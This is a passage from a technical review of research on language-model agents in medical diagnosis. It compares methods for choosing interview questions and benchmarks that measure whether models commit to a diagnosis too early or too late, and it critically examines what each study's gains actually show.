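On average, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than the model that asked nothing, which is the comparison Wong and colleagues emphasise. Naive questions alone accounted for 21.2 of those points, and MedClarify's method added the other 5.7. With GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, its lead on the MediQ cases was 2.3 points, or about three of the 129 patients.

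MedClarify asked fewer questions per case than the naive version (8.96 versus 9.81), so its lead didn't come from asking more. The way it updates the diagnosis might explain the lead. Wong and colleagues describe question selection as the only difference between the two systems, but they also credit Bayesian updating for MedClarify's faster fall in uncertainty, so the naive version apparently lacked it. MedClarify's confidence was also better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the naive version. Having the same reader make diagnoses from both sets of finished interviews would show how much of the 5.7-point lead came from the questions.

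Choosing questions by information gain alone worked less well. That version also lacked Bayesian updating, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two extra terms or the updating made the difference.

Much of the information MedClarify recovered was test results. Wong and colleagues masked one type of information at a time in the NEJM cases. MedClarify led the naive version by 22.8 points when they masked imaging and by 9.8 points when they masked laboratory findings. In one example, it asks a man with a painful rash for the result of his cold agglutinin test, a blood test for certain antibodies. As on SDBench, the simulated patient can supply results that few real patients would know.

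### When the patient doesn't know

If the simulated patient has no information on a point, MedClarify drops the exchange from the record. The probabilities therefore shouldn't change, but the agent has used up one of its ten questions. This is safer than treating "I don't know" as a "no", because a patient who hasn't looked at her legs, for example, has given no evidence against a swollen calf.

The better solution is to account for the chance of a missing answer when choosing a question. Suppose 30% of patients haven't taken their temperature, whatever disease they have. The fever question then gives no information in 30% of interviews, so its expected gain falls from 0.139 bits to 0.097. If everyone can answer the leg question, its expected gain stays at 0.130 bits, and it becomes the better choice. MedClarify's formula has no term for missing answers, so a question about a scan the patient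 never had can score as highly as one about a symptom she has noticed.

In their version of Twenty Questions, Kriz and colleagues include "maybe" as a third answer with its own probability, which lowers the value of ambiguous questions. The same method would work for "I don't know" in a medical interview. An illness can leave a patient too confused to answer, so "I don't know" is sometimes evidence about the diagnosis, and its probability should then differ between diseases.

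### Training a model to ask better questions

MedClarify needs about ten extra calls to the language model for every question it asks. Another approach is to train the model beforehand to write a good question at the first attempt. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method called ALFA.

They started with follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people describe health problems and others reply. They then defined six qualities of a good question. Any question should be clear, focused and answerable. A medical question should also be accurate, help with the diagnosis and avoid steering the patient towards a particular disease. For each quality, a large language model wrote a better and a worse version of the original question. Another check removed pairs where the intended difference wasn't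 apparent, leaving about 80,000.

Training made a small model more likely to write the better question in each pair. In the main version of ALFA, Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each quality and then averaged the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour.

They tested the trained models in MediQ's simulated interviews, on 302 multiple-choice questions based on the forum posts. They changed only the question generator and kept the simulated patient, the diagnosing model and the rest of MediQ's modules the same.

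| | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Trained to imitate the forum's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Trained on "better" and "worse" questions, without separate qualities | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ALFA | 87.8% | 88.1% |

The larger model's improvement was 47 more correct answers out of 302. Because the diagnosing model was the same, this is good evidence that the questions mattered. It doesn't prove that each question was more useful, because interviews can differ in length even under the same stopping rule. If the rule ends the interview once the agent is confident, an agent that gets clear answers will stop sooner than one that gets vague answers.

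For the larger model, most of the gain came from imitating the forum's questions. ALFA's six qualities added only 2.3 points (seven questions) over the simpler "better" and "worse" training. For the smaller model, they added four points.

Oddly, ALFA scored slightly higher than the diagnosing model did with complete information (86.8%). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions guide clinical reasoning as well as gather facts. That is possible, since a well-chosen question can hint at the diagnosis. But the difference for the 8-billion-parameter model is only four test questions, so it could also be chance.

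Questions that judges prefer don't always lead to more accurate diagnoses. GPT-4o preferred one trained version's questions to the untrained model's 98% of the time, and medical experts also strongly preferred them. That version reached 84.4% accuracy, while another, whose questions were preferred in only 65% of comparisons, reached 86.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulated patients partly explain this. Their records contain only what people on the forum had asked about, so an unusually good question may get no answer.

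### Rewarding information gain during training

Kriz and colleagues also train the model that asks the questions, but they reward it for information gain instead of showing it examples of good questions. They call this amortising the calculation, because the heavy computation happens during training and the finished model can ask questions without repeating it. Their method, AR-BED, took 39 seconds for a game of Twenty Questions, about 61 times faster than BED-LLM with the same small model.

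During training, the small model reasons about the game so far and proposes a question. GPT-5 then estimates how likely each answer would be for each item on a fixed list, such as 200 animals. A program uses these estimates to calculate the question's expected information gain, which becomes the reward. The small model therefore doesn't have to rely on its own probability estimates.

Rewarding a question's expected gain worked better than rewarding the gain from the answer the model actually got. The trained model identified 43.3% of animals with the first reward and 34.0% with the second. A good question can get an unhelpful answer by chance, and averaging over the possible answers avoids penalising the model when this happens.

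The choice of list also affects accuracy. When Kriz and colleagues trained one model on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, the first identified 41.3% of animals and the second 16.7%. Asking "Is it a mammal?" is useful only if some animals on the list aren't mammals. A medical agent trained only on lung diseases might likewise learn that questions about the legs are useless.

Another experiment tested whether a model can learn to ask a question that is useful only because it helps choose later ones. It used 32 invented diseases and 24 tests, with the tests divided into three groups of eight. Only one group was informative for any given patient, and a 25th test showed which. That test gave no information about the disease itself, so a model rewarded one step ahead didn't learn to use it, but a model rewarded two steps ahead did. After five tests, the two-step model identified the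 disease in 75.0% of cases, compared with 30.2% for the one-step model.

In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking ahead increased the information gained only slightly. Medical interviews may fall in between. Asking whether a patient takes any medicines tells the doctor little by itself, but it can lead to a decisive question about one of them.

For the medical test, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate version of the model on guessing games about skin, nerve and digestive diseases. This version and the untrained model then interviewed the same simulated patients from MediQ. GPT-5 played the patient, and another copy of GPT-5 made the diagnosis without seeing the asker's reasoning. Both askers had to ask exactly five questions and could not stop early, so only their questions differed.

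On 95 skin cases whose diagnoses weren't on the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7%. On 92 cases from specialties that the training hadn't covered, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. These gains are only four and five more correct diagnoses, so they could partly be chance. However, the average probability that GPT-5 assigned to the correct diagnosis also rose, from 76.0% to 79.2% on the skin cases and from 72.8% to 78.1% on the others.

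This is the cleanest of these comparisons, but the task is easier than open diagnosis because the asker and the diagnosing model both see four possible answers, one of which is correct. The asker only has to find facts that distinguish between them, whereas a doctor must first think of the right disease.

### Checking the diagnosis before stopping

REFINE, the questioning method that Long and colleagues developed, doesn't calculate information gain or train the model. It divides the work into four roles:

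1. The collector asks questions and orders tests until it thinks it has enough.
2. The organiser turns the conversation into a structured summary.
3. The reasoner proposes a diagnosis from the summary.
4. The verifier checks whether the evidence supports that diagnosis. If important information is missing, it describes the gap and sends the collector back to the patient.

If the reasoner proposed pneumonia too early for the woman with the blood clot, the verifier could flag the missing question about recent operations, so proposing a diagnosis is partly a way to find the next question.

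Long and colleagues compared REFINE with three simpler methods on EviMed. In plain prompting, one model both asks the questions and makes the diagnosis. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before each action. The third method, summarise-then-diagnose, uses REFINE's first three roles without the verifier. The limit was again 16 turns, each of which could be a question or a test. The table below gives diagnostic success, information coverage and number of turns, all averaged over EviMed's five sources.

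| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 40.7% / 39.8% / 11.9 | 32.2% / 49.4% / 8.1 | 22.3% / 50.1% / 7.1 |
| ReAct | 46.4% / 43.9% / 9.7 | 34.3% / 51.1% / 7.5 | 21.4% / 40.8% / 4.6 |
| Summarise-then-diagnose | 51.0% / 51.9% / 12.3 | 37.6% / 55.6% / 9.2 | 24.1% / 44.4% / 5.6 |
| REFINE | 51.5% / 56.4% / 14.9 | 39.4% / 63.9% / 13.7 | 26.6% / 46.0% / 6.5 |

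With GPT-5-mini, REFINE's success rate is 10.8 points higher than plain prompting's, but the verifier seems to account for very little of that gain. Summarise-then-diagnose does almost as well as REFINE with 2.6 fewer turns. REFINE uncovers more facts, but few of the extra facts change the diagnosis.

ReAct gives better evidence of improved questioning. GPT-5-mini found more facts with ReAct than with plain prompting, in about two fewer turns, so its questions and test orders must have been more productive. Some of the higher success rate may still come from reasoning before the final diagnosis. With the smallest model, ReAct mainly shortened interviews, and both coverage and success fell.

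With REFINE, the smallest model's success rate rose by 4.3 points, although the model took fewer turns and uncovered fewer facts than with plain prompting. This is probably because a small model reasons better from a short summary than from a long conversation, not because it gathered better evidence.

Extra turns probably explain part of REFINE's benefit for Qwen2.5-72B, which took 13.7 turns with REFINE instead of 8.1. When Long and colleagues varied the turn limit on a set of difficult cases, REFINE stayed ahead of plain prompting at every limit. This suggests that extra turns aren't the whole explanation, especially at low limits, where neither method can take many. But REFINE also had its summary and separate diagnosis at every limit, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of its questions.

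Swapping models between the roles shows how much the verifier's ability matters. In this table, one model collects the information and another does everything else.

| Collector | Organiser, reasoner and verifier | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.2% | 63.9% |

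The best combination has the small model asking questions and the larger one, GPT-5-mini, checking. Long and colleagues suggest using a small, inquisitive model for the conversation and a stronger one for the reasoning. However, with a verifier of its own size, the small model found only 46.0% of the facts, so part of the improvement in coverage must come from GPT-5-mini's feedback.

The checking also takes time. With Qwen2.5-7B, a turn took about 16 times as long under REFINE as under plain prompting.

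### Guiding the questions with a Bayesian network

Like Pathfinder, *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) uses a network of diseases and findings with explicit probabilities, but a language model builds the network. The model extracts symptoms and risk factors from a small set of patient notes, uses medical reference pages to decide which diseases they are linked to, and estimates the strength of each link. The network for DDXPlus covers all 49 diseases and cost about $16 to build, whereas Pathfinder's needed thousands of expert judgements.

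During an interview, one part of the system matches the patient's words to symptoms in the network and marks each symptom as confirmed, denied or unmentioned. The network then updates the probability of each disease. A language model reads these probabilities and the conversation, then either asks about the main remaining uncertainty or ends the interview. Finally, the model ranks five diagnoses, again with access to the network's probabilities.

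Saley and colleagues first gave the model the probabilities only while it was asking questions, and then also when it made the diagnosis. The patients came from DDXPlus and from hospital notes about lung diseases. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks.

| | No network | Network guides the questions | Network also helps with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, DDXPlus | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
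| Qwen3 4B, hospital notes | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B, DDXPlus | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B, hospital notes | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

In three of the four rows, the network helped more with the diagnosis than with the questions. Even the improvement at the first step may not come from better questions alone, since the model also used the probabilities to decide when to stop.

The benefit disappeared with stronger models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.78 on DDXPlus without the network and 0.76 with it. Its score rose by 0.05 when the network's final list included the correct disease, but fell by 0.23 when the disease was missing. The smaller Qwen model gained more from a list that included the disease (0.21) and lost less from one that didn't (0.17).

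Missing links are one likely reason for bad lists. If the network has no link between a disease and a symptom, it gives that symptom a probability of 0.001 in patients with the disease. Suppose one disease causes a cough half the time, and the builder overlooked the link between cough and a second disease. A single "yes" about coughing then favours the first disease by a factor of about 500. Another of Saley and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They replaced parts of the network with versions based on DDXPlus's full set of cases. Once the list of symptoms was right, correcting the links brought the biggest improvement, raising Qwen3 4B's score from 0.54 to 0.67.

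Saley and colleagues also tested an agent that always asked the question with the highest expected information gain according to the network. This raised the DDXPlus score of the weakest model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, from 0.27 to 0.39. It made almost no difference to the two small Qwen models, and it lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 0.61 to 0.51. Saley and colleagues attribute the poor results to the method looking only one question ahead. The network's probabilities may also have contributed, because they were badly overconfident before calibration and an agent following a strict formula can't disregard them as a language model can. Repeating the test with the calibrated network would help distinguish between these explanations.

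The way the simulated patients answered also helped the network. They normally said no when the notes didn't mention a symptom, and the network counted each "no" as evidence. When Saley and colleagues had the patients sometimes guess or express uncertainty instead, the network still helped the small models on these two sets of cases, but usually by less. For example, Qwen3 4B's gain on DDXPlus shrank from 0.10 to 0.02.

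### Going back to the patient in rounds

*MEDDxAgent* (Rose, Hung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises its diagnosis between rounds of questioning. A central program sets goals for a short conversation with the patient. A second component searches Wikipedia or the medical database PubMed for relevant information, and a third ranks the possible diseases. The program uses the new ranking to set goals for the next round. It can run the components in a fixed order or choose which to use next.

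In one example, a nine-year-old girl is short of breath and has a whooping cough. After the first round, the system ranks whooping cough first and croup second. By the last round, it correctly ranks croup first.

Rose and colleagues measure this kind of progress by how many places the correct disease moves up the list per round. If it starts at rank r₁ and finishes at rank r_N after N rounds, the intermediate steps cancel out and the average progress is

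(r₁ − r_N) / (N − 1).

A disease that moves from sixth to first in three rounds scores 2.5, whatever its rank in the second round. An agent whose first list is poor has more room to improve, so the measure is useful only alongside final accuracy.

In tests of GPT-4o and two Llama models on 100 patients from each dataset, top-1 accuracy reportedly improved by more than ten percentage points. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the questions, because each round can add retrieved medical knowledge and another attempt at the diagnosis as well as more answers from the patient. The ranking component can also use similar patients with known diagnoses, which may particularly help on DDXPlus, where all the patients come from the same knowledge base. To isolate the effect of the questions, a researcher could keep the retrieval and the example patients, fix the number of questions,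 and compare goals based on the current ranking with goals set at the start.

### Better questions, more questions or a better diagnosis

The experiments differ in how well they rule out the other explanations for a gain.

| | Length of the interview | Diagnosis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-BED against the untrained model | Five questions each | Same model, same method | 4.2 and 5.4 points |
| ALFA against the untrained 8B model | Could differ | Same model, same method | 15.6 points |
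| MedClarify against naive questions | 9.0 and 9.8 questions | Same model, apparently different updating | 5.7 points |
| REFINE against plain prompting, GPT-5-mini | 14.9 and 11.9 turns | Same model, with a summary and checks added | 10.8 points |
| ProbMedTOD, network for questions only | Could differ | Same model, same method | 0.01–0.06 in mean reciprocal rank |
| MEDDxAgent | Repeated rounds | Retrieval and example patients added | More than 10 points |

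AR-BED and ALFA provide the best evidence that better questions improve diagnosis. Their gains aren't directly comparable because they started from different levels of accuracy. The untrained model in the AR-BED test was already right about 88% of the time, which left little room for improvement, while ALFA used older and weaker models and started from about 73%.

The published gains for REFINE and MEDDxAgent are for the whole system. This may not matter to a hospital choosing between systems, but a developer who copied only the questioning part might get a much smaller gain. The same is true of ProbMedTOD, where about half or more of the improvement came from giving the model the network's probabilities at the end.

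A good questioning method may also matter less as models improve. ProbMedTOD's network stopped helping once the underlying model was strong, and MedClarify's lead on the MediQ cases was smaller with GPT-5.1 than with Llama. Stronger models may already choose reasonable questions without a formula. But they still lose accuracy when they have to interview the patient, as GPT-5 did on EviMed, so they have room to improve.

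Although the two askers in Kriz and colleagues' test had five questions each, they gave GPT-5 different facts to work with. A test of questioning has to allow this, but it makes other skills harder to study. Researchers need to give every agent the same facts in the same order to measure how well it revises its differential or whether it commits to a diagnosis too early.

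## Experiments that reveal the evidence on a fixed schedule

In a fixed-schedule experiment, every model receives the same findings about a patient, one at a time and in the same order. After each finding, the model can only wait for the next one or give a diagnosis. Because the model asks no questions, a wrong diagnosis means that it answered before it had enough evidence or misread the evidence it had, not that it chose poor questions.

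### Exam cases, one finding at a time

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MINT, a benchmark of this kind built from 1,035 exam-style cases. A language model split each case into short pieces, such as the patient's age, the main complaint or a blood result. The average case takes about nine turns. Models that received all the pieces at once were nearly as accurate as they were with the original text, so splitting the text did little harm in itself.

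Fang and colleagues tested 11 models in two ways. In one version, the multiple-choice question comes first, and the instructions tell the model to wait if it has too little information. It can change its answer as more findings arrive. In the other version, the question comes last, so the model cannot answer early. These are GPT-5-mini's results on 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions:

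| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole case at once | 95.5% |
| Question first, first answer | 76.5% |
| Question first, final answer | 94.8% |
| Question last | 95.0% |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 76.5% accurate, 19 points below its accuracy when given the whole case, but it recovered almost all of the loss by revising them. It corrected a wrong first answer in 20.0% of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.7%, which brought its final accuracy to 94.8%. It could therefore interpret the findings once it had them. In most simulated interviews, though, the first diagnosis ends the case, so the agent cannot correct it.

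Fang and colleagues report, alongside GPT-5-mini's results, that more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, compared with 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nine-turn cases, Claude gave its first answer at turn 6.5 on average, and those answers were only 6.4 points less accurate than its answers to the whole case. However, it never answered 22.0% of these cases. The accuracy figures must exclude unanswered cases, because Claude's 90.1% accuracy for first answers and the 22.0% unanswered add up to more than 100%.

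Fang and colleagues report that wrong-to-right revisions outnumbered right-to-wrong ones by up to 10.6 to 1, although GPT-5-mini's ratio on MedQA is slightly higher, at about 12 to 1. Waiting for more evidence helps only if the model can use it, and some small models got worse as they received more. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-3B changed 16.0% of its answers from right to wrong and only 9.6% from wrong to right.

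### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to different turns within each case to test whether some findings prompt an answer more than others. When the results came at the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75.0% of cases. It did so in 13.9% of cases when they came at the fifth turn and 8.3% when they came at the tenth. The effect was stronger for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests (88.0% with early results) than for others (45.5%).

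The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases. The comparison also exaggerates the effect, because GPT-5-mini had probably answered most cases by the tenth turn and had few first answers left to give.

Answering sooner did not make the first answers noticeably worse. Across all MedQA cases with laboratory findings, GPT-5-mini's first-answer accuracy was 76.8% when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. Fang and colleagues say that holding back laboratory findings prevents a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3 points. That number matches the gap between Claude's first answers when the question came first (69.1%) and its answers when the question came last (92.4%). The laboratory results came late in both cases, so the gap measures the effect of moving the question, not of holding back the results.

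### Defining sufficient evidence

MINT shows whether an early answer was wrong, but a correct answer at the second turn could still be a lucky guess. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks the point in each case at which the evidence becomes sufficient. Its benchmark, MedEVM, has 1,050 cases from published case reports, averaging 25.6 findings each. The model sees ten possible diagnoses at the start and chooses from them. Its first answer is final, and a case that ends without an answer counts as a failure.

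If C(t) is the set of listed diagnoses that fit all the findings up to turn t, and y* is the correct one, the sufficiency boundary is

t* = min{t : C(t) = {y*}},

the first turn at which only the correct diagnosis still fits. Let s be 1 from the boundary onwards and 0 before it, and let c be 1 if the model answers at a given turn and 0 if it waits. Then

premature error = c × (1 − s)

delayed error = (1 − c) × s.

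Here is an invented timeline with four candidate diseases. For simplicity, it assumes that the patient has only one of them and that each test is reliable enough to rule diseases out.

| Turn | New finding | Diagnoses that still fit | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short of breath for two days | Asthma, heart failure, pneumonia, embolism | 0 |
| 2 | Knee surgery three weeks ago | Asthma, heart failure, pneumonia, embolism | 0 |
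| 3 | Normal breathing test | Heart failure, pneumonia, embolism | 0 |
| 4 | Normal heart scan | Pneumonia, embolism | 0 |
| 5 | Clot visible on a lung scan | Embolism | 1 |
| 6 | Swollen left calf | Embolism | 1 |

The boundary is turn 5. A model that answers "embolism" at turn 2 makes a premature error, even though the diagnosis is correct. A model that waits until turn 6 makes a delayed error at turn 5. A model that answers "pneumonia" at turn 5 answers at the right time but gives the wrong diagnosis.

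MedEVM's standard is strict. A doctor might reasonably start treating the embolism at turn 4, before the scan, because Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold can be far below certainty, but MedEVM would count that decision as premature.

### Too early, too late or never

Feng and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows when five of them answered.

| | Before the boundary | At the boundary | After it | Never |
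|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8% | 43.7% | 6.8% | 33.7% |

The models that tended to wait longer often never gave an answer, and lack of knowledge was not the main reason. In cases still open at the boundary, the models assigned the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86.

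Some early answers may be due to the prompt, under which the model should answer once the evidence "uniquely identifies one diagnosis" or, more loosely, once the model can exclude the alternatives "with adequate confidence". Counting answers as premature only if they come more than two turns early reduces the premature share to 21.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, but only to 96.0% for Qwen3-8B.

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, made the timing of answers much worse. The seven models that Feng and colleagues tested with it answered early in 94.1–99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The experiment does not show why, but one possibility is that the model settles on the best candidate so far while reasoning and then reports it as a final answer.

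### Making the models wait

To measure the effect of answering too early, Feng and colleagues reran every case in which a model had done so. In the reruns, they ignored any answer given before the boundary and kept revealing findings. From the boundary onwards, the model could again answer or wait.

| | Cases answered too early | Accuracy on them, originally | Accuracy on them, made to wait | Gain over all 1,050 cases |
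|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19.4% | 67.8% | 38.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 points |

Across the nine models, accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points. Each model received the same findings in the same order in both conditions, so this is good evidence that premature stopping caused many of the errors. A better stopping rule could not fix all of them, however. When Qwen3-8B had to wait, it answered all 1,041 cases but still got 44% of them wrong, despite having enough evidence to identify the disease.

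No real agent could use this method, because finding the boundary requires knowing the diagnosis. The choice of cases probably also makes early answers look more harmful than they usually are. Feng and colleagues removed questions that strong models could answer consistently from superficial cues, and early guesses tend to be right on those questions.

### The order of the findings

In another test, Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the boundary. In 29.0–52.9% of comparisons, the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two versions.

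Much of this effect seems to come from early stopping. A model that answers after five findings has seen different facts if the order is different. When a model reached the boundary in both versions, it had the same facts each time, and the outcome changed in only 6.2–20.6% of cases. (This range leaves out Qwen3-8B, which reached the boundary both times in just seven cases.)

Some of the remaining changes may have little to do with medicine. When Feng and colleagues kept the findings in the same order and only reassigned the letters A to J among the ten diagnoses, 9.7–28.8% of outcomes changed. Models this sensitive to labels will probably change some answers after almost any edit to the text.

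A single misleading finding can also change the diagnosis. In one case, a man has gradually lost hearing in one ear because of a ball of fungus in the middle ear. Just before the tissue sample that reveals the fungus, Feng and colleagues inserted a hearing-test result that suggests ordinary fluid behind the eardrum. They made similar insertions in 318 cases, with a strong and a weak version of each misleading finding. Early in the case, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points more than the weak one.

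Before the boundary, a model can reasonably consider the wrong disease more likely because of misleading evidence, but it is a mistake to answer based on that evidence. Being misled is harder to justify after the boundary, yet strong misleading findings inserted there still reduced how often the models ranked the correct diagnosis first at the end of the case, by 3.9 to 17.9 points.

### EVD-Harness

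Feng and colleagues then built EVD-Harness, a system that makes an existing model justify a diagnosis before submitting it. They first compiled a reference wiki from other case reports, describing which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. At each turn, the system works as follows:

1. It adds the new finding to the patient's record and retrieves wiki pages about the candidate diseases.
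2. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. If it proposes one, a separate call to the same model checks whether the findings favour that diagnosis over the others, and whether missing information could change the choice. This reviewer, called the witness, must quote the findings it relies on.
4. The system checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record.
5. It submits the diagnosis if the witness accepts it and the quotations match. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

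The table gives each model's result alone and then with EVD-Harness. Unanswered cases count as errors.

| | Accuracy | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
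| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8's gain of 51.1 points with EVD-Harness comes mostly from answering more often. Without the harness, it answered 40.2% of cases and was right in 34.2% of all cases, so about 85% of its answers were correct. With the harness, about 93% of its answers were correct.

In a test on 200 cases, much of Claude's improvement came without the wiki or the witness. When Feng and colleagues showed Claude only its last two actions and used the system's response format, its accuracy doubled from 37.5% to 75.0%. Adding the wiki and the witness raised it to 86.5%. The shorter history may have helped because a long record of Claude's own "wait" replies had encouraged it to keep waiting. For the other four models, the same two changes lowered accuracy slightly or substantially, so their gains depended on the wiki and the witness.

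Removing the wiki lowered scores by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the witness lowered them by 3.5 to 9.0. EVD-Harness therefore works partly by giving the model more medical knowledge, so better timing does not account for all of its gain. The witness can also lower scores when no more evidence is coming. On a separate set of questions that presented the whole case at once, Claude scored 69.8% with the witness and 77.6% without it.

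The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. Kimi-K2.6 on its own answered too early in 49.6% of cases in this experiment, but in only 17.0% in the main experiment. The two sets of runs must have differed in their settings or their sample of cases.

### Who decides when the evidence is enough

Language models also set the sufficiency boundaries. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol independently marked the boundary in each case, and Feng and colleagues kept a case only if all three chose the same turn. After this and other checks, 1,810 of 7,472 usable questions remained. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 94.0% of them accurate.

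Requiring agreement probably makes the boundaries more reliable, but it removes cases where it is debatable whether the evidence is enough, and doctors see many of those. The boundary also depends on the list of candidates. If pneumonia were not on the list in the invented timeline, the boundary would move from turn 5 to turn 4. Without a list, some rare disease might fit the evidence until the end.

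Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, avoided both problems by using psychiatrists' judgements and no list of options. They divided 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital into up to five sections, from the presenting symptoms to other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists marked the first section at which a diagnosis was justified. When both thought a note contained enough information, they chose the same section 94.1% of the time.

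Most of the nine models' diagnoses were still premature under a neutral prompt, but that prompt only asked for a diagnosis, so the models were partly following instructions. A second prompt told them to diagnose only with sufficient evidence and otherwise to ask for more. Premature diagnoses became much less common, but the models missed many diagnoses that the psychiatrists thought the notes supported. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more did not solve this problem.

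Diagnoses made at the right section were more accurate than premature ones. But the two groups contain different patients, so some of the difference may come from how hard the cases were. The psychiatrists had also read the whole note before deciding when it became sufficient. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have led them to choose too early a point. If so, the models' diagnoses were even more premature than the results suggest.

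### When waiting has a cost, and when it doesn't help

MedEVM does not penalize waiting until the findings run out, which happens at turn 21.3 of 25.6 on average. A model could therefore score well by waiting through most of every case, but the same delay could harm a patient with a blood clot.

Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, study a setting where delay matters more. A model follows a conversation between patients and emergency crews without taking part, and must decide when to suggest a diagnosis. They train their own model with a reward that is reduced when it delays a correct answer.

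They also tested Claude and GPT models newer than those in MINT and MedEVM, with thinking mode off. On 60 simulated emergency calls, Claude Opus 5's first diagnosis was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% after the full conversation. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 75.0% and 81.1%. On 69 history-taking conversations, both models' first diagnoses were two to three percentage points less accurate than their final ones.

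Answering early therefore lowered these models' accuracy only a little, perhaps because the models are better or because the task is different. In the emergency set, each call accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. A clinician who read the same emergency transcripts also committed early, after 19.2% of the conversation on average, and was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% after reading the full conversation. Claude Opus 5 dates from July 2026 and GPT-6 Sol from September, and later models may time their answers differently.

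In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care from increasingly long portions of a conversation with a nurse. Overall, the ratings did not become more accurate after the opening exchange about the main complaint. Deleting that exchange changed the models' accuracy throughout the conversation, while deleting later parts made almost no difference. Letting the models reason before giving a rating did not generally help.

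When Srirag and colleagues let the models choose when to commit to an urgency rating, most did so earlier than three clinicians reading 50 of the same conversations. The clinicians' ratings agreed closely with the correct ones, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.887, while the best model reached 0.295. (Weighted kappa counts large errors more heavily than small ones.) Making the models wait would probably not have brought them up to the clinicians' level, because their ratings were poor even at the end of the conversation. Rating urgency is a different task from diagnosis, but the result shows that a model can stop too soon and also be unable to use what it would have learned by waiting.

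### From a schedule to an interview

When findings are revealed on a fixed schedule, an agent that waits always gets another one, and the findings usually lead towards the answer. An agent that questions a patient can't count on either. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), GPT-5.5 requested facts about a case in its own words, and only 58.7% of its requests produced a new fact. Another 25.3% repeated a known fact, and 16.0% matched nothing in the case.

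Choosing the right facts also mattered more than ordering them well. In 100 cases, putting the facts GPT-5.5 had obtained into a better order raised its diagnostic score by 9.3 points. Replacing them with facts the model picked after seeing the whole case added another 26.7 points. Fixed-schedule experiments can measure the effect of order but not the effect of choosing facts, because the researchers have already chosen them.

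Fixed-schedule experiments also can't show why an agent stops asking questions in an interview. It may be overconfident, as many models in MedEVM seem to be, or it may have run out of useful questions.

MedEVM also differs from an interview in the kind of evidence it provides. Every case report had to include at least two test results, and the finding that settles a case is often a scan or a tissue sample. An agent that can only ask questions may never get enough evidence to settle the diagnosis, so it needs a rule for ending the interview while several diseases are still possible. Testing such a rule requires interviews where the agent asks the questions.

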